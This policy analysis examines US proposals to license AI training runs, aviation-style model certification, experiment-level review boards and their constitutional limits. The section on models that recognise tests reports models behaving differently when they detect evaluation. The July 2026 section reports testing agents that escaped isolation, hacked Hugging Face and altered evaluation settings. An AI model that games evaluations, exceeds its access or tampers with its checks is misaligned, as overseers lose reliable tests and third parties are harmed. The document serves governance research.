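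The nuclear comparison fits the bill's procedure quite well. American reactors have traditionally needed one permit to build and another licence to operate. Panels of three, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, hear disputes over these permits and licences. Another commenter on *RTFB* wanted a similar balance for the bill's appeals, with mostly technical members and a legal expert to keep the process fair.

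The nearest match in biology is the select agent programme, which also binds private laboratories. But it works from a list of known pathogens, while the AI judges would have to decide about systems nobody had built yet.

### What became of the bill

No member of Congress appears to have introduced the model bill. By July 2024 the Center for AI Policy was asking for much less. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) cited the difficult legislative climate of an election year and sought agreement on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. The Center released its redraft of the bill in April 2025 and offered to let congressional offices use any part of it without crediting the Center.

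By then the Center was running out of money. Green-Lowe appealed publicly for donations, writing that its usual donors had declined to continue and that it would have to close within 30 days without new funding. It shut down in 2025. Hiring mistakes and donors' preference for research over lobbying contributed to the closure.

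## A certification process for training runs modelled on aircraft approval

Under the Center for AI Policy's model bill, a company would forecast a model's capabilities to get a training permit, and would write its own plan for what to do if the forecast proved wrong. *Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, would have a regulator write that plan instead, and describes how this would work. Its author, Cole Salvador, was a Harvard undergraduate funded by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. He adapted the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for approving new types of aircraft and added parts of the FDA's drug approval process.

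### Five phases and a Board

Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration, which he places in the Energy Department only to make the design concrete. It would regulate any model whose planned training takes more than 10^26 operations, counting initial training and fine-tuning. It could also regulate a slightly smaller project, or one with an unusual design.

| Phase | What happens | What the agency must accept before the next phase |
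|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The company discusses its plans informally with the agency | A report of the computing it plans to use |
| Before Training | The company applies to train, and the agency checks its claims | A Training Authorization |
| Training | The agency monitors the run while both sides plan the final tests | The list of requirements, the test plan and the finished model |
| Compliance Showing and Finding | The company tests the model, and the agency repeats some of the tests | A certificate stating where and how the company may deploy the model |
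| Post-Deployment | The company reports incidents and the agency inspects | None, but the agency can suspend or revoke the certificate |

The design combines training approval with release approval. A Board would oversee each major project, and Salvador expects most projects above the threshold to need one. Its members would be independent machine-learning experts, the senior agency officials and inspectors assigned to the project, and any consultants the Board asked for. The Board could accept or refuse the company's documents at each gate, including the final certificate.

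The same Board would follow a model from plan to certificate, so the people who accepted a forecast would see how it turned out. The model bill's randomly chosen panels would not have had this advantage. But *Certified Safe* does not specify the Board's size, its voting rule or who appoints the outside experts, and it provides no appeal. The experts' independence would matter little if officials outnumbered them.

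### The application to train

The Board would decide whether training may start on the basis of one document, the Training Authorization Application. It has five parts:

- the model's details, including its architecture, its training data and where the company plans to deploy it
- a timeline giving the exact number of operations and each stage of training
- estimates of the model's capabilities at several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model
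- safety measures for the training period, including regular tests
- the security of every site that will hold the model, matched to the attackers it can keep out

The checkpoint estimates matter most because the other protections depend on them. For each checkpoint, the company would predict the model's scores, give a range for each score, and support the predictions with data from smaller models or earlier projects. The Board would require safety and security measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than predicted.

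Salvador argues that companies would have good reason to forecast accurately. A company that forecast too high would pay for protection it did not need, while one that forecast too low would risk a pause. This encourages accurate predictions more than narrow ranges, since a result is unlikely to exceed a wide range. Salvador would accept wide ranges for especially novel models, which are the most likely to produce surprises. The agency could give companies a reason to keep ranges narrow by basing its security requirements on the top of the range.

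The design sets no deadline for the Board's decisions, although Salvador counts delay among the most serious problems. He hopes the Board would get faster with practice, and notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 in 2022. Even 11 months would be very long in an industry where, he says, no company's lead lasts more than a year.

### When a checkpoint exceeds its forecast

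In an invented example, a company gets permission for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which would take 50,000 chips about four months. In its application, the company predicts how many tasks the model will solve in a test of hacking skill. The Board approves a data centre that can keep out criminal gangs but not foreign intelligence services, and judges this security adequate if the finished model scores no more than 65% on the test.

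| Share of training done | Approved forecast | Result | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% (range 15–25%) | 22% | – |
| 50% | 34% (range 28–40%) | 52% | – |
| 75% | 45% (range 38–52%) | – | 68% (range 60–76%) |
| 100% | 54% (range 45–63%) | – | 80% (range 70–90%) |

The first result is within its forecast range, so training continues. The second is 12 points above the top of its range, so the company has to revise its later forecasts. Salvador would not insist that the company explain the jump, which it may not be able to do. The company could instead restore confidence by showing that the new abilities are not a serious concern, or by getting its next predictions right.

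Here, though, the revised final score is far above 65%. The Board could demand stronger safety and security measures while training continued. It could also pause the run if the new forecast would probably have led it to refuse the original application. A pause is likely because the data centre is not secure enough for a model that scores 80%. Salvador gives an even clearer case, in which a model matches the best existing models after only a third of its training and its developer expects it to improve much further.

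At the rental price assumed earlier for Belfield's proposal, a 30-day pause would cost the company up to $72 million. That gives the company a strong incentive to forecast carefully, but also to hide a bad result, and it runs the checkpoint tests itself. *Certified Safe* would have inspectors visit during training, but it does not state how long a pause may last or what a company must show to end it. It also does not expressly let the Board cancel a run, although the Board could later refuse to certify the model.

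### The certification basis

During training, the agency and the company would also write the certification basis, a list of requirements that the finished model must meet. The FAA writes one for each new aircraft type. Its standard rules are exact, and require, for instance, that a twin-engine airliner be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the runway. When a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions. The Airbus A380 needed 32, including one for the stairs between its decks. An AI agency might add a condition if a model proved able, during training, to use the internet by itself.

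Salvador wants each requirement to be demonstrable, meaning that there is a reliable test that safe models pass and unsafe models fail. Without such a test, the Board could only guess. Demonstrability limits what the list can contain, because rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

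Requirements must also be specific, with a number or a definite result wherever possible, so that the company knows what it must achieve and the Board cannot easily change the standard afterwards. The list must be comprehensive because the certificate depends only on it. If the list left out a danger, a model could meet every requirement and still be unsafe.

It is hard to make a list of requirements both specific and comprehensive. A maximum score on a particular bias test is specific but covers little. A rule that the model must not help anyone build a weapon covers much more, but the Board would have to decide what counts as help. Salvador suggests starting with broad principles and adding exact rules as regulators learn. For a broad requirement, the company would submit something like a safety case. This is sensible, but in its early years the agency would rely heavily on its own judgement,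 which the list was supposed to replace. Salvador also accepts that even a complete list might not be enough, because separate failures can combine.

### Why aircraft and drugs

Salvador chose aviation partly because companies develop aircraft and AI models in similar stages. They design a product, spend heavily to make a testable version, test it, release it and monitor it. He also cites the FAA's safety record. American commercial aviation had two deaths from 2010 onwards, with more than ten million flights a year.

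That figure is weaker support than it looks. The accident data stop in 2022, so they omit the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington, which killed 67 people. The figure also covers only American aviation, so it leaves out the 346 people who died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019, the best-known recent failure of aircraft certification. Salvador himself mentions that Boeing covered up what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the plane.

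He does not discuss the review of biological research or explain why he prefers aviation and drugs as models. One likely reason is that the FAA and FDA judge a finished product and can keep it off the market, whereas most American biology reviews only advise a funder. But the Training Authorization resembles biosafety review more than anything in aviation. A biosafety committee decides whether an experiment may begin, while a company can build a prototype aircraft without the FAA's permission. The committee also matches the containment to the expected hazard, as the Board would match a site's security to the forecast. The closest step in drug approval is the application to begin trials in people, which the FDA reviews within 30 days.

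Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine the drug comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which *Certified Safe* quotes often. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA. They think the comparison holds for incentives. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so they need to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge their next product. Salvador expects the same of AI companies, whose models become outdated within about a year. Carpenter and Ezell also argue that a regulator with higher standards than the company's own will make the company test more.

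They think the comparison fails because drug approval relies on "large samples and well-defined risks". A drug trial can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who did not, and the FDA has a century of experience with what goes wrong. An AI agency would review a few models a year, each different from the last, and would have little record of serious harm to learn from.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study based partly on interviews with 20 experts, compares AI models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It argues that several of the FDA's practices are worth copying, including requiring developers to prove that their products are safe, having wide access to their data, and building up knowledge from each approval that the agency can use in the next. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose, unlike a medical device,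 and its dangers can originate in the training data, during training or in a customer's product, whereas a device's dangers begin when the company distributes it.

Under the FDA's shortcut for medical devices, a company can bring a new device to market by showing that it resembles an approved one. Over several generations, the devices can drift far from the original. An AI rule that exempted any model resembling a safe one could allow the same drift.

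The Ada Lovelace Institute would require companies to give notice of large training runs but would require approval just before a model reaches the market, the point at which it thinks risks most obviously spread. Salvador, like Anderljung and colleagues, wants approval at an earlier stage as well because of the risk of theft. He accepts that a first version of the system might cover only release and add training approval once models became more attractive to thieves.

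The AI Now Institute (2024), an American policy research group, doubts that the FDA's approach suits general-purpose models. It thinks the approach fits particular uses of AI best, and that listing every possible harm from an underlying model in advance may be impossible. For those models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. It also points out that a drug has to work as well as be safe, while AI policy has mostly considered risk. Salvador's certification basis has the same gap. The FDA can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects if the benefits outweigh them, but the Board would have no comparable way to weigh a model's potential benefits against its risks.

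### Hidden internal use

Salvador grades 12 practical obstacles and calls five of them "deep", meaning that the system would not work without much more research. The five are delay, the deployment of models without permission, and the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements, proving that a model meets them, and keeping the compute threshold up to date.

A company could have the Board certify one model and then release a different one without permission. Salvador finds secret use inside the company equally troubling. After a supervised run, a company could copy the model and give it to its engineers while the Board was still reviewing it. Salvador's system would allow internal use with a certificate, but the company could lose its lead while waiting for one.

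It would also be hard to tell use from testing. An engineer who asks a new model to speed up the company's training software may be evaluating its abilities, or may just want faster software. *Certified Safe* does not say how to distinguish the two, so even an honest company could not be sure what it was allowed to do.

Salvador relies mainly on whistleblowers, whom he would protect and reward. His precedent is Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. The deception came out when an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told regulators. Salvador is also reassured that a company must train a model before misusing it and that large training runs are easy to detect. That does not help here, because the agency would already know about the model and would need to find out who was using it.

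To check that an uncertified model was used only for approved tests, the agency would need records of inference, the computation that runs a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing rules that use compute thresholds and found that all of them count training compute and none imposes a duty based on inference. The agency could require logs from every data centre that held an uncertified model, and its inspectors could compare them with the approved test plan. A large internal deployment would be difficult to hide from this check, but use by a few engineers might go unnoticed.

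### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may behave differently in testing than in use, because some models can tell when they are being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), this can skew test results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it thinks it is in a simulation without real consequences.

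The best evidence that this matters comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning.

Other findings are less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effect varied in size and direction between models. It also cites another 2026 study that found at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models that anyone can download. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. That might be only because obviously dangerous situations look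 more like tests and are also easier to refuse. Suspicion did not consistently change outcomes, and in one case a model concluded it was probably in a test but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

Even a modest effect could make a certificate unreliable. Suppose the certification basis allows harmful behaviour in at most 3% of trials. A model recognises 60% of the trials as tests and does nothing harmful in them, but behaves harmfully in 5% of the rest. Its measured rate is 0.4 × 5% = 2%, so it passes. If it behaves in real use as it does in the trials it fails to recognise, its actual rate is 5%, which is above the limit.

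Salvador would have the agency secretly choose which of the company's experiments to repeat, and build a private collection of its own tests. These are good defences against a dishonest company, but a model could recognise the agency's tests as easily as the company's. His demand for full access to the model is more useful, because access to its internal workings would let the agency try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and then run the test again. If the result changed a lot, the Board should not rely on the first score.

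This check would work only if the agency could detect a model's awareness of being tested. *SayDo* detected none in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely to judge. A model may recognise a test without writing about it. Until evaluators can measure this awareness, many behavioural tests will not meet Salvador's standard of reliability, and the Board would have to give more weight to security, monitoring and limits on how people may use the model.

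### A threshold that ages

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Better algorithms let a company get the same capability from fewer operations, so dangerous models fall below the line. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a run above it. Salvador cites the same eight-month halving of the computing needed as MIRI did, and adds that chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years. Over four years the combined effect is

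2^(48/8) × 2^(48/24) = 64 × 4 = 256

A model that cost $150 million in 2024 would then cost about $600,000 to match in 2028. Salvador quotes a similar projection of $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

He concludes that the agency would probably have to raise its threshold to avoid regulating anyone with a few chips. But this conflates cheaper chips with more efficient algorithms. The cheap model of 2028 would need only about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, so the 10^26 threshold would not cover it. A run that did cross the threshold would still cost about $38 million, because only better chips make a fixed number of operations cheaper. The agency would face many small applicants only if it kept lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. The main problem with a fixed threshold would be the dangerous models trained below it.

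Developers also have more ways to stay below the threshold than the 2024 estimates account for. *Beyond Training* lists fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and using more computation each time someone runs the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds distillation, which transfers much of a large model's ability to a small one, and notes that training a model to reason at length can take little extra computation.

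Salvador's threshold covers later training better than one that counts only the initial run, since his timeline has to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, he suggests that small changes to an existing model might not need a Board. A small amount of later training can now make a large difference, so a separate limit on it would help. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which would ban any run above 10^24 operations and any later training above 10^23. The four proposals that give numbers set their bans at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so experts are far from agreeing on a figure.

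The trigger could also count inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a rough measure of capability:

a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the measure gave equal weight to training computation and computation per task, a model with a tenth of the training computation and ten times the computation per task would get the same score. A regulator could not easily calculate this score before training, because the computation per task depends on how people later use the model. But the certificate could limit the computation allowed for each task.

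Basing the threshold on training cost instead of the number of operations would make matters worse. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a cost threshold would exempt increasingly powerful models. The California report accepts that any threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

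Despite these weaknesses, *Beyond Training* keeps compute thresholds as a first filter at the training stage, but not as a way to govern models afterwards. An agency using this filter would also need to examine some smaller projects. Salvador would let it do so when a design was unusual, but he does not explain how the agency would learn about projects too small to report.

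## Proposals to review dangerous AI experiments, and their constitutional limits

A compute threshold would miss some dangerous experiments, such as training a small model to be better at hacking in order to measure the danger, or letting AI agents design and run the experiments that improve their successors. Under experiment-level review, a board would look at what the researchers plan to do, regardless of how much compute it uses.

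Biologists have worked under similar rules since the NIH Guidelines of 1976. Quartz and *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, in Harvard International Review, both recommend this history as a source of lessons for AI. Far fewer writers have worked out who would sit on an equivalent AI committee and what it could forbid.

### Why the trigger is hard to write

Evaluators often have to elicit a dangerous ability to find out whether a model has it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, treats this as necessary for abilities including hacking, weapons knowledge and AI research. It adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities, as opposed to testing for them, could be too sensitive to share.

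That distinction would be a reasonable trigger for review, but it is hard to draw precisely. Evaluators sometimes retrain a model to find the most it could do, because an attacker could do the same. Making them wait for a board's permission might delay the discovery of a dangerous ability. Automated AI research is even harder to single out, since engineers already use models for routine parts of the work.

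*Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language research, found that ethics boards typically review machine-learning projects that involve human subjects or annotators, and rarely consider wider effects on society. It describes one alternative, the Ethics and Society Review, which examines research proposals when scientists submit them. Stanford tried this by making the review a condition of some AI grants, so its reach was limited, like that of most biological review.

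Companies also have internal boards. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) notes that earlier proposals for such boards discussed membership and meetings but included no observations of a board at work.

### A committee copied from biosafety

The fullest design based on biological review is *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (October 2019), by Sara Jordan, a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech. It compares the committees that oversee research on people, animals and recombinant DNA. Jordan thought biosafety committees were the best model because they deal with the most uncertain science. She proposed that each institution have a local AI committee and that a federal committee review the riskiest projects.

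Whether a project is reviewed depends on its risk group, which is based on how severe the harm could be and whether countermeasures exist. Group 1 includes software that adjusts a video game to the player. Group 2 includes autocorrect and diagnostic software, because people who rely on them may lose skills. Group 3 systems could interfere significantly with people's decisions or welfare. Group 4 covers irreparable harm with no foreseeable countermeasure, and Jordan's example is a superintelligent system that can copy itself beyond human control. A parallel set of groups covers autonomous machines such as cars.

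Researchers would only have to notify the local committee of group 1 work, but would need its approval before starting group 2 work. Work in groups 3 and 4 would generally involve the federal committee as well. A local committee would have at least seven human members, including people with expertise in AI design and at least one person from outside the institution. Jordan also wanted a member to speak for the AI as its abilities grew, much as vets do for laboratory animals.

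Her federal committee's power is unclear. Under the NIH rules she adapts, the most hazardous experiments needed "review and approval" by the NIH director, but her top tier requires only "review". She doesn't settle which agency would lead or who would be accountable for a harmful project that a committee had approved. She recognises that Congress would have to act, and cites the Animal Welfare Act, which binds private laboratories as well as grant holders.

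Jordan modeled the federal committee on NExTRAC, the renamed Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. But NExTRAC does not review the safety of specific experiments (Third World Network, 2020), so her design follows the committee's earlier role.

The categories are also outdated. One requires a "self-correcting" system in a loosely controlled, networked setting to go before the federal committee, and that description might fit most of today's AI agents. Another requires researchers to get federal advice before they test "kill switch" mechanisms in mature systems. This makes some sense, because a failed test could let a system loose, but it would delay work that a safety board should want more of.

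The recombinant DNA committee had a better way to handle large numbers of applications. It saw every gene therapy protocol but selected only some for public review, according to *Future Oversight of Recombinant DNA Research* (2014). If five companies each ran 20 tests of dangerous AI abilities a week, a board would receive 5,200 applications a year, too many to study closely. If standing approvals covered 99% of them, the board would have 52 left to review.

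Some of those 52 would eventually become routine. Medical Xpress reported in *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (2013) that the Institute of Medicine had found most of the committee's individual gene therapy reviews no longer added benefit. The institute still suggested the committee as a model for reviewing human research that uses other new technologies.

### Dual-use categories for language models

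The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity listed seven kinds of life-science experiment that deserve special care. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), of the French research centre CEA-Saclay, rewrote the list for AI in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They replaced making a pathogen more harmful with generating persuasive disinformation, creating deepfakes or improving cyberattacks, and they replaced undermining a vaccine with outpacing countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software.

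Grinbaum and Adomaitis answer one obvious objection, that pathogens exist in nature and AI models do not, by noting that the altered bird flu viruses of 2011 did not exist in nature either. A more serious problem is that the biological categories describe how an experiment changes a particular microbe, while several of the AI versions describe what language models in general can do. A board that used the AI versions to decide what to review would have to review almost every large model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis might accept this, since they would classify powerful generative AI research as dual-use research of concern, and they value that label partly because it raises political awareness.

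### Biology experiments that feed AI

More recent proposals that borrow from biology tend to regulate the biological side of the problem. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), which cites the recombinant DNA committee, proposes that the government create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules for new data based on the pathogen family, the characteristics measured and the quantity collected, and would itself review a small set of more worrying types of experiment.

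This trigger is easier to apply than Jordan's, because a laboratory knows which virus it will study and roughly how much data it will collect. Approved researchers would work with the data inside secure computing systems, which Congress would help fund so that small laboratories could comply. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should be able to download such data anonymously (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). The controls would be less effective for data already online, which anyone can use to retrain a published model.

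Other groups would extend existing rules. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) suggested that Congress apply federal dual-use oversight to computational research and to private companies. The July 2026 policy on risky life sciences research did neither in full, though it does cover proposals to make dangerous agents that researchers designed on a computer, Nextgov reported. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants a national biotechnology agency to close gaps in dual-use oversight, including those that AI creates. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which organised the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, would prohibit training models on the most dangerous dual-use research.

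*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) considers AI systems that plan experiments and control laboratory equipment. It recommends dual-use review within institutions and human authorisation for each high-risk experiment. It warns that human review can become perfunctory, so it also recommends physical safety devices that work independently of the AI.

### Boards with other models

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a hypothetical central project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The project's safety board would be modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. By law, its members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.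 A similar list for AI would be harder to compile because there is less agreement on what counts as expertise. The nuclear board can investigate and make recommendations, but the Energy Secretary may reject them.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a regulator that would issue three kinds of licence to developers above set compute thresholds. The proposal would also prohibit certain capabilities, including unauthorised replication and "autonomous self-improvement". The ban on self-improvement is the most direct attempt to control automated AI research, but a ban needs a precise definition even more than a review does.

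| Proposal | Trigger | Reviewers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Risk group of the project | Local committees and a federal one | Local approval; federal power unclear |
| *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* | Type of pathogen experiment and data | Independent national board | Data rules and direct review of some experiments |
| *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* | Work of one central project | Experts in catastrophic AI risk | The nuclear model only investigates and recommends |
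| ControlAI | Compute thresholds and named capabilities | A national regulator | Licences and prohibitions |

Jordan's proposal appears to be the only developed design for a national AI committee modeled on one for biology. She wrote it before large language models became a public concern. None of the American bills described so far is modeled on the recombinant DNA committee, the biosecurity board or local biosafety committees.

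### Classified research and the First Amendment

A board with binding power would also have to survive legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) tests two schemes against the US Constitution. Alex Mark wrote it as a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, supervised by a researcher at MIRI. MIRI calls the paper a starting point and says the subject is outside its team's expertise.

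Mark calls the first scheme approval regulation. An agency would set safety tests and certify a model before its developer opened it to users or published its parameters. Mark suggests applying the certification standards from when a company starts planning the model, and cites Salvador's aviation-style procedure.

His other proposal is to classify sensitive AI research, which would make it secret. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons design is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment it exists until the government releases it, even if a university or private company produced it. Classification would limit what researchers can tell others, but it would not by itself stop an experiment.

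Mark thinks the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms that engineers write to train a model. He considers the parameters less likely to qualify, because nobody uses them to express ideas to another person. A model's outputs would probably count as its user's speech. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that outputs are not protected speech, though he describes a growing body of scholarship arguing that they are.

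If the First Amendment does apply, classification is harder to defend than approval. An order not to publish is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unlawful. According to Mark, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". That is very hard to show for a paper about a possible future danger.

A licensing scheme that covers speech is also a prior restraint, but courts accept some of these schemes. The agency must have clear standards, decide promptly and allow court review, and the government must justify any refusal. If the rule applies regardless of what the speech is about, the government faces an easier test and has to show only a substantial link to an important interest. A rule that a released model must not be able to copy itself to other computers concerns what the model does, while a rule against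 publishing a method for making models copy themselves concerns what a researcher wants to tell people.

Mark accepts that a ban on bioweapon instructions would be based on their content. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, and he thinks it could meet both requirements for weapons of mass destruction.

### How well the cases support the argument

The general presumption against censorship is solid, but several of Mark's precedents are weaker than he suggests. The phrase about irreparable damage comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart used the phrase in a separate opinion that one other justice joined. The Court's short opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden, so the exact test is less settled than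 the quotation implies.

Mark's best precedent for classification is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). A federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but a newspaper then printed much of the information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on the point. The case shows that a judge may enforce secrecy when the danger is grave enough, but that an order against one publisher achieves little once others have the material. AI researchers can copy and test each other's methods far more easily than a reader could build a bomb.

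Mark relies on *Bernstein*, a 1999 decision about encryption software, for the idea that computer code can be speech. The appeals court withdrew that decision a few months later to rehear the case, and never replaced it. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), so the idea still has support from an appeals court.

His main precedent for restricting dangerous content is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which let the government forbid a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation. But the Supreme Court limited its ruling to support given in coordination with such groups, and expressly declined to rule on independent speech. A scientist who publishes a paper independently has a stronger claim than the charity had.

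Controls on products have stronger legal support. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and accepted the government's concern about data collection, which was unrelated to the content of the videos.

These constitutional limits would not necessarily make it hard for the government to stop an experiment. Running AI agents against a computer network is mainly conduct rather than speech, and federal law has long required permission for certain experiments on listed pathogens. Writing code is closer to speech than growing a virus is, so a court would want to know that the board had refused permission because of the danger and not because it disliked the likely findings. But an order to stop a dangerous test would probably be easier to defend than one forbidding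 the researchers to describe it.

### Authority, delay and hearings

Administrative law is a more practical obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of their own powers. Mark concludes that no agency can approve models or classify AI research unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

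*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* gives a more optimistic assessment of current powers. It lists funding conditions among the promising ones, along with the laws on industry and trade, but puts the select agent programme in a weaker group. Mark's caution is supported by a later ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), in which the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, one of the laws the memorandum favoured, does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

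Even with a new law, an agency could be slow to write its rules. By Mark's figures, White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 and can take 180, and review of the final version can take another 90. Together these steps take 210 to 360 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. The agency also needs separate clearance to collect standard information from ten or more companies. Mark says this can take up to 208 days, but the steps he lists add up to 268 if they run one after another.

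He proposes that Congress exempt the agency from most of these steps. Critics attacked the Center for AI Policy's model bill for weakening similar checks. Public commenters can also spot a bad rule before it does harm. Congress could let urgent rules take effect at once but require the agency to take comments and issue a revised version within a few months.

Mark also discusses fair treatment under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. The Fifth imposes nearly the same duties on a federal board. A company that has only planned a model probably has no legal entitlement to build it, but the agency may have to hold a hearing before revoking a licence it has already granted. Mark cites *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. He recommends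 licences that expire, so that companies do not acquire a permanent entitlement.

In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize food without first hearing the owner if inspectors thought the food was unfit to eat. A board could probably halt a dangerous experiment on the same principle if it offered a prompt hearing afterwards.

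A company might also complain that the board had singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of access from one homeowner before connecting her water, but only 15 feet from others. The Court allowed her claim to proceed. Mark thinks AI companies would rarely win such cases, but a board should record why it treats one laboratory more strictly than another.

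He leaves aside the rule that the government must pay for property it takes. According to Lawfare, courts might protect trade secrets from disclosure in some circumstances, but there is little guidance on which disclosure rules they would strike down. That uncertainty affects the public register of AI projects that Jordan wanted. She pointed out that drug companies already list their trials publicly without giving up their secrets.

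### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), reported that five agents had also changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers.

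The harm came from a test inside the company, not from a customer using a product. A review before release would have considered what users might do with the model, and might well have required this kind of test. A board that had approved the training run could have helped only by attaching conditions to later testing. S. 2938, the 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, would not require approval for either training or release.

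Experiment-level review fits the case best because the danger came from combining hacking ability, many agents and inadequate isolation. But the criteria for triggering review would have to cover such experiments. Under Jordan's rules, the tier depends partly on whether the setting is networked. OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated, so it might in good faith have put the test in a lower tier, much as a funder could decide not to refer a project under the 2017 pathogen framework. A better rule would cover any large test of offensive hacking, whatever the developer expected, and would require someone other than the developer to check the isolation first.

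A local biosafety committee is a closer model for reviewing such tests than a national panel, because it can inspect the laboratory as well as set containment requirements, and one approval could cover a series of similar tests. A developer licence could achieve much the same by setting isolation standards for all the company's evaluations. The existing biological bodies would have had no role, because the test involved no pathogen and no research grant. Classification would not have prevented the break-in, and it might have kept other companies from learning how the isolation failed.

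The First Amendment would be a weak defence for a company that refused to isolate such a test, since breaking into someone else's computers is not speech. California went to court after the attack, suing OpenAI on 16 November and alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

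## US proposals of 2026 to review models before release

Most federal proposals of 2026 focus on the point just before a developer releases a model, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test inside the company. Events earlier in the year help explain this focus. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a finished model with unusually strong hacking skills, and officials had to consider who should be able to use it. They could test the model directly, which is not possible with a training plan.

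### Voluntary tests and two restricted models

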